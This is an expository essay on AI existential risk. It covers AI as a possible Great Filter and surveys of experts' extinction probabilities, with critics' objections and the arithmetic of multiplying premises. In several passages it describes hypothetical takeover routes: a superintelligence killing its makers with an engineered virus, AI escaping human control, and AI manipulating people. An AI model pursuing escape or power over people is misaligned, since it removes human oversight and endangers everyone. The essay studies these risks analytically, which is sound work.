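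Machines might also survive and stay at home. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) discusses an argument by a writer named Popov that AI would make civilisations more rational, and so less inclined to expand if their motives had mainly been prestige or romance. The paper accepts that prestige has been a human motive but rejects the conclusion that no AI would expand. Preserving knowledge or reducing the risk of extinction would be sensible reasons to send out at least small probes and archives, which astronomers might not notice. But both ideas require every civilisation to behave this way, since, as Bostrom points out, a single one that expanded would be enough to fill the galaxy.

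### AI as the filter

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett proposes that AI stops nearly all civilisations before they can live securely on more than one planet. He argues that AI advances quickly because it is mostly a matter of computing, while space travel has to overcome harsh conditions and limits on energy and materials. He suggests that a technological civilisation typically lasts between 100 and 200 years.

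Garrett tests this against the Drake equation, which estimates N, the number of civilisations in the galaxy that are sending radio signals at any one time. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by the chance that a star produces such a civilisation and by L, the number of years the civilisation lasts. Using optimistic values for everything except L, he gets N ≈ 0.01L. If L is 100 to 200 years, N is only one or two, so it's not surprising that searches have found nothing.

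His equation explains the lack of radio signals much better than the lack of visitors. It implies that a new civilisation appears in the galaxy about once a century. If that rate had held for five billion years, 50 million would have appeared. For none to have spread, the filter would have to stop all but about one in 50 million, and it would have to stop their machines as well.

Garrett recognises that machines would be well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy. He also finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would need its makers, and suggests that it might kill them with an engineered virus. A virus would leave the machine free to expand. He also describes a war fought with AI weapons before superintelligence arrives, which could destroy both sides. Such wars would explain the silence from other civilisations only if almost every civilisation fought one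 and almost none left survivors who rebuilt. Bostrom notes that a civilisation could collapse a thousand times and still have had time to reach the Earth.

Explanations based on other technologies face the same difficulty. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) considers a civilisation in which a million people are each able to end it, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in any year. The yearly risk is then one in a thousand. Half of such civilisations would end within about 700 years, and only one in 10²⁴ would last 56,000 years. But about 82 per cent would still exist after 200 years. If they could launch self-copying probes within a few centuries, most would do so before anyone ended them.

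### Whether the silence needs explaining

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had already argued that the silence may not need an explanation like Garrett's. They object to using a single best guess for each factor in the Drake equation when the real values are extremely uncertain.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a simple example that multiplies nine factors to get the chance of a civilisation at each star. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If all nine have the middle value, 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance of its having none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if each factor is equally likely to have any value in its range, the chance of an empty galaxy is about 21 per cent. The average is still 100 civilisations, but much of that average comes from cases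 where the galaxy is very crowded, while in many other cases a few low factors leave it empty.

The real uncertainty is far greater than in this example, mainly because nobody knows how easily life begins. Sandberg and colleagues used their own estimates of what science can and can't rule out to calculate a 52 per cent chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that it is alone in the observable universe. Taking the silence into account raises these figures to between 53 and 99.6 per cent for the galaxy, and between 39 and 85 per cent for the observable universe. The increase is small if the only evidence is a lack of radio signals from nearby stars, and much larger if a spreading civilisation would have reached us by now.

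The silence is also much stronger evidence about the past than about the future. It greatly lowers the paper's estimate of how often life begins, but lowers its estimate of a civilisation's typical lifetime by a factor of about two at most. The obvious place for the filter is therefore the origin of life, the factor people know least about. On this view, the silent sky is very weak evidence that machines, or anything else, will soon destroy humanity.

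The percentages depend on judgement, particularly about the origin of life, where Sandberg and colleagues allow for an enormous range of possibilities. When they instead combined other researchers' published estimates, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy, before taking the silence into account, fell to 30 per cent. That is still high enough that an empty galaxy would not be very surprising. Their conclusion about the future would change if scientists could narrow the uncertainty about the earlier steps to less than a factor of about 10 million.

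If life on Mars had begun independently of life on Earth, life would probably be common, and the filter would be more likely to come after life begins. Bostrom therefore hopes that Mars has never had life. If only bacteria were found there, living or fossil, the filter could still lie in our past, at the evolution of complex cells or of intelligence. An animal fossil would rule out many more of the early steps. Even then, AI would be a good candidate for the filter only if it regularly destroyed itself along with its makers.

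## How likely experts think these outcomes are

Published probabilities of an AI catastrophe come from asking people. In one of the first polls, in 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists about the risk that machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the rest substantial, and a few overwhelming (quoted in Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). Later surveys asked for percentages, which look more precise but depend heavily on the question.

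### Estimates from 2008 to 2022

In July 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom asked people at an Oxford conference on catastrophes how likely various disasters were before 2100 (*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, 2008). The median estimate for human extinction was 5 per cent from superintelligent AI, 5 per cent from nanotechnology weapons, 0.5 per cent from a nanotechnology accident and 19 per cent from any cause.

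The participants treated AI differently from other dangers. Their median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that a natural pandemic would kill at least a billion people, but only a 0.05 per cent chance that one would kill everyone. For superintelligent AI both figures were 5 per cent, which suggests they expected an AI that killed a billion people to kill everyone. The survey was informal, and people who attend a conference on catastrophes are probably more worried than most. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

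In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 6 from all causes. His figure for all natural causes was 1 in 10,000, well below the upper limit implied by humanity's long survival. Ord warned that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. The estimates cover more than extinction, because he also counts outcomes such as a permanent tyranny as existential catastrophes.

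The Forecasting Research Institute got much lower figures from a 2022 tournament of specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events months or a few years ahead. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 per cent. The tournament counted a fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

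Skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to an event decades away, and the superforecasters also underestimated how fast AI would improve. They gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent estimate less, though someone can underestimate the speed of progress and still be right that AI won't kill everyone.

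### Newer surveys

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. In the survey, carried out in autumn 2023, they asked roughly half the researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent.

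AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent. The analysis covered 1,580 researchers, and about 10 per cent of those invited had responded. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania notes that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1 per cent and a quarter were at or above 25 per cent. He concludes that the field has no consensus for an outsider to trust.

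Opinion probably changed less than the doubling of the median suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%, and the mean rose by only about two percentage points. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published, and they predate the Hugging Face attack and METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably includes too few researchers at the leading companies, which now publish less.

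| Asked in | Respondents | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Conference participants | Superintelligent AI kills everyone by 2100 | 5% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2022 | AI experts | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 2023 | AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| 2024 | AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% |

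The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel of AI experts and compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the public. In late spring 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a disaster that killed at least 10 per cent of the world's population. A Bloomberg article, reported in Greek by Insider.gr, treats the institute's work as the best attempt at an answer. The article concludes that AI will probably not kill us all, but that the odds are worryingly high. A disaster that killed 10 per cent would leave about 7.5 billion people alive, so the question does not measure the risk of extinction.

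The panel also disagrees about much simpler matters, such as AI's progress in mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the panel's 2025 answers on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81 per cent or more, and another quarter at about 30 per cent or less. Given this spread, their disagreement over extinction is not surprising.

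Language models agree with one another far more than researchers do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) asked 241 models the AI Impacts question. The middle 90 per cent of their answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, compared with 0 to 70 per cent among researchers surveyed in 2023. This agreement does not make the 10 per cent figure more likely to be correct, because the models were trained on much of the same text, probably including the surveys. Kauk thinks their answers are unlikely to be independent judgements.

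### What individuals said in 2026

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to make AI follow human intentions, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that he was speaking for himself, not the company, and that he considered the risk from present models low. The summary above L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) instead attributes the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changes the period to "this decade", which would leave about four years rather than ten.

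Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Common Dreams. When the BBC asked him about Hubinger's figure, he said that 10 per cent within a decade did not seem unreasonable. But he has also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. His figure is better read as a judgement that the risk is serious than as a calculation.

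Christiano, now a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, avoided giving a percentage. In September he said there was a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. In November he told a lecture audience that, for most of them, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident", according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). An AI accident could be the most likely cause of death without having a probability above 50 per cent. For a typical member of the audience, it would have to be more likely than cancer or heart disease, each of which causes roughly a fifth to a quarter of deaths in rich countries. His claim could also be true if an AI accident killed many people but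 humanity survived.

In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Soares says the most likely outcome is that literally everyone dies, down to "the last human drawing the last breath". In their book, however, he and Yudkowsky make a conditional prediction that everyone will die if someone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods. They campaign to prevent anyone from building one.

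### Those who reject the estimates

People who dismiss the danger do so for different reasons. The cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denies that superintelligence is coming, and Common Dreams quotes her as saying that the risk is "the technofascists" and not the software. Yann LeCun expects AI to become very capable but thinks people can manage it. In the interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed, he argued that developers would improve AI gradually and that new technologies have always led to countermeasures. For example, he said a person's AI assistant would block another AI's attempts to manipulate them, much as a filter blocks spam. This defence depends on the defenders' AI being about as capable as the attacker's, which it might not be after an intelligence explosion. It also depends on people surviving the attacks that get through, which they might not if the attack were an engineered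 plague.

The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, objects more to how the danger is presented than to estimates of its likelihood. He argues that the AI industry has shaped the debate by presenting its products as the work of geniuses, so that journalists assume the people who build AI must know best how dangerous it is. He is right that building AI does not make someone an expert on extinction, which also depends on disease, farming and politics, among other things. But Good and Vinge discussed the danger decades before today's AI companies existed. Half the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey also gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, even though researchers from those companies were probably under-represented.

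Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Hubinger's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of extinction by 2036 largely fails that test, because if people are still alive then, he can say that the other 90 per cent happened. Researchers can test some of the premises behind such estimates, though, as METR did for the speed of AI research and Hong and colleagues did for laboratory work by novices. The estimates are more useful when forecasters state their premises.

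Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also argues that asking AI researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. Portfolio describes a study that let more than 4,000 AI researchers name their main concern in their own words, and only 3 per cent named existential risk. This is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, because a person can think that AI has a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity and still worry more about false information, which they expect to cause harm every day. But it shows that existential risk is less prominent in most researchers' minds than the surveys might suggest. In AI Impacts' online *FAQ*, the survey's organiser replies that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust its methods are.

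### Why the numbers differ

Most of the surveys and quotations above concern different outcomes. AI Impacts combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, so a researcher who expects machines to rule a healthy human population might answer 40 per cent while giving extinction a 1 per cent chance. In 2023 Christiano gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but a 20 per cent chance that most people would die in that period, an estimate that includes cases where some survive.

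People often drop this distinction when they cite the figures. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that many experts see around a 10 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction, although the AI Impacts question also covers disempowerment. They also quote Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent, but that estimate was for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could include catastrophes from which civilisation recovers.

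"Catastrophe" can mean something much smaller still. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, but losses of more than 100 billion dollars were enough to count as one. In the study itself, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), participants imagined different levels of effort to reduce the risks, so the results also depend on what organisations and governments do.

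Some survey questions are conditional. In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom asked specialists to assume that machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. On average, respondents gave an 18 per cent chance that the long-run effect would be "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Someone who gave that answer but thought there was only a 50 per cent chance that such machines would exist this century would put the overall risk this century at 9 per cent or less.

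The period also matters, because Hubinger's 10 per cent for one decade is a much more alarming claim than 10 per cent for the rest of the century. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent per decade from 2026 to 2100, the total would be 1 − 0.9^7.4, or about 54 per cent. His estimate doesn't commit him to that total, since most of the danger might come in the years when people first build superintelligence.

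Estimates differ greatly depending on who is asked. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the average chance of an existential catastrophe was 24 per cent among people who had attended conferences on human-level AI, but 8 per cent among the most cited AI researchers and 6 per cent among members of a Greek AI association. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a larger gap. Before the event, held at Harvard, the audience's median estimate was about 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers who were asked nearly the same question in 2023. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are likely to be worried already, though AI had also advanced a great deal since the 2023 survey.

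Selection might also push the figures down. People who think AI is very dangerous may avoid working on it, and those who do work on it have careers, and sometimes fortunes, that depend on AI being worth building. Nobody knows which effect is stronger. Grace and colleagues tried to reduce selection bias by telling people little about the survey's content before they agreed to take part, but this could not correct for who had become an AI researcher.

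Small changes in wording can produce inconsistent answers. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked a different group about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. The median was 10 per cent, twice the figure for all AI advances, although the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but put the equivalent date for automating every occupation at 2098. Both results suggest that many respondents form their estimates when they read the question instead of reporting ones they already held.

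### Premises that multiply and routes that add up

Suppose an argument for extinction has six premises, all of which must be true. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. Someone who gives each 95 per cent gets 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. Two people who think every premise is likely can therefore disagree about whether to expect extinction.

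The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used this method in a 2021 report on whether AI that seeks power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave his six premises probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 5 per cent. A year later he said his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent.

Multiplying the probabilities of several premises can make almost any outcome look improbable. People hesitate to give any premise 99 per cent, so splitting one step into three can lower the result. The premises are also connected. If machines turn out to be far better than people at planning, they are more likely to be able both to escape human control and to keep control themselves. Multiplying those two probabilities as if they were independent gives too low a figure.

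A chain of premises also describes only one way for the outcome to happen. People might die in a deliberate attack, from the waste heat of machine industry, or because they gradually lost the means to live. If each of three independent routes had a 26 per cent chance, the chance that at least one would happen is 1 − 0.74³, or about 60 per cent. But real routes share premises, above all that someone builds very capable machines. If all three routes shared three of their six premises, and every premise still had an 80 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 45 per cent, still far more than the 26 per cent for a single route.

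Soares has argued that human survival requires many things to go right. If it required six, each with an 80 per cent chance, humanity would have only a 26 per cent chance of surviving. The same arithmetic can make either extinction or survival look unlikely, depending on which one the author assumes requires many steps. Choosing between these assumptions requires a view about what would happen if people built a superintelligence and did nothing special to control it, which is what Soares and his critics disagree about most.

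### Outcomes the surveys leave out

None of these surveys covers the end of biological life or the loss of all intelligence. Even the 2008 questions on nanotechnology were about how many people would die. The surveys' percentages are therefore not estimates of the chance that grey goo will consume the biosphere or that machines will disappear along with humans.

The surveys' figures for human extinction set an upper limit on how likely respondents can consistently think the end of biological life or of all intelligence is, because both outcomes include human extinction. Someone who gives human extinction a 5 per cent chance must give the end of biological life 5 per cent or less, and probably much less if they think microbes deep underground would survive. Researchers could find out how much less by also asking those who give a figure for extinction how likely bacteria would be to survive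 if AI killed every human, and how likely the AI would be to survive.
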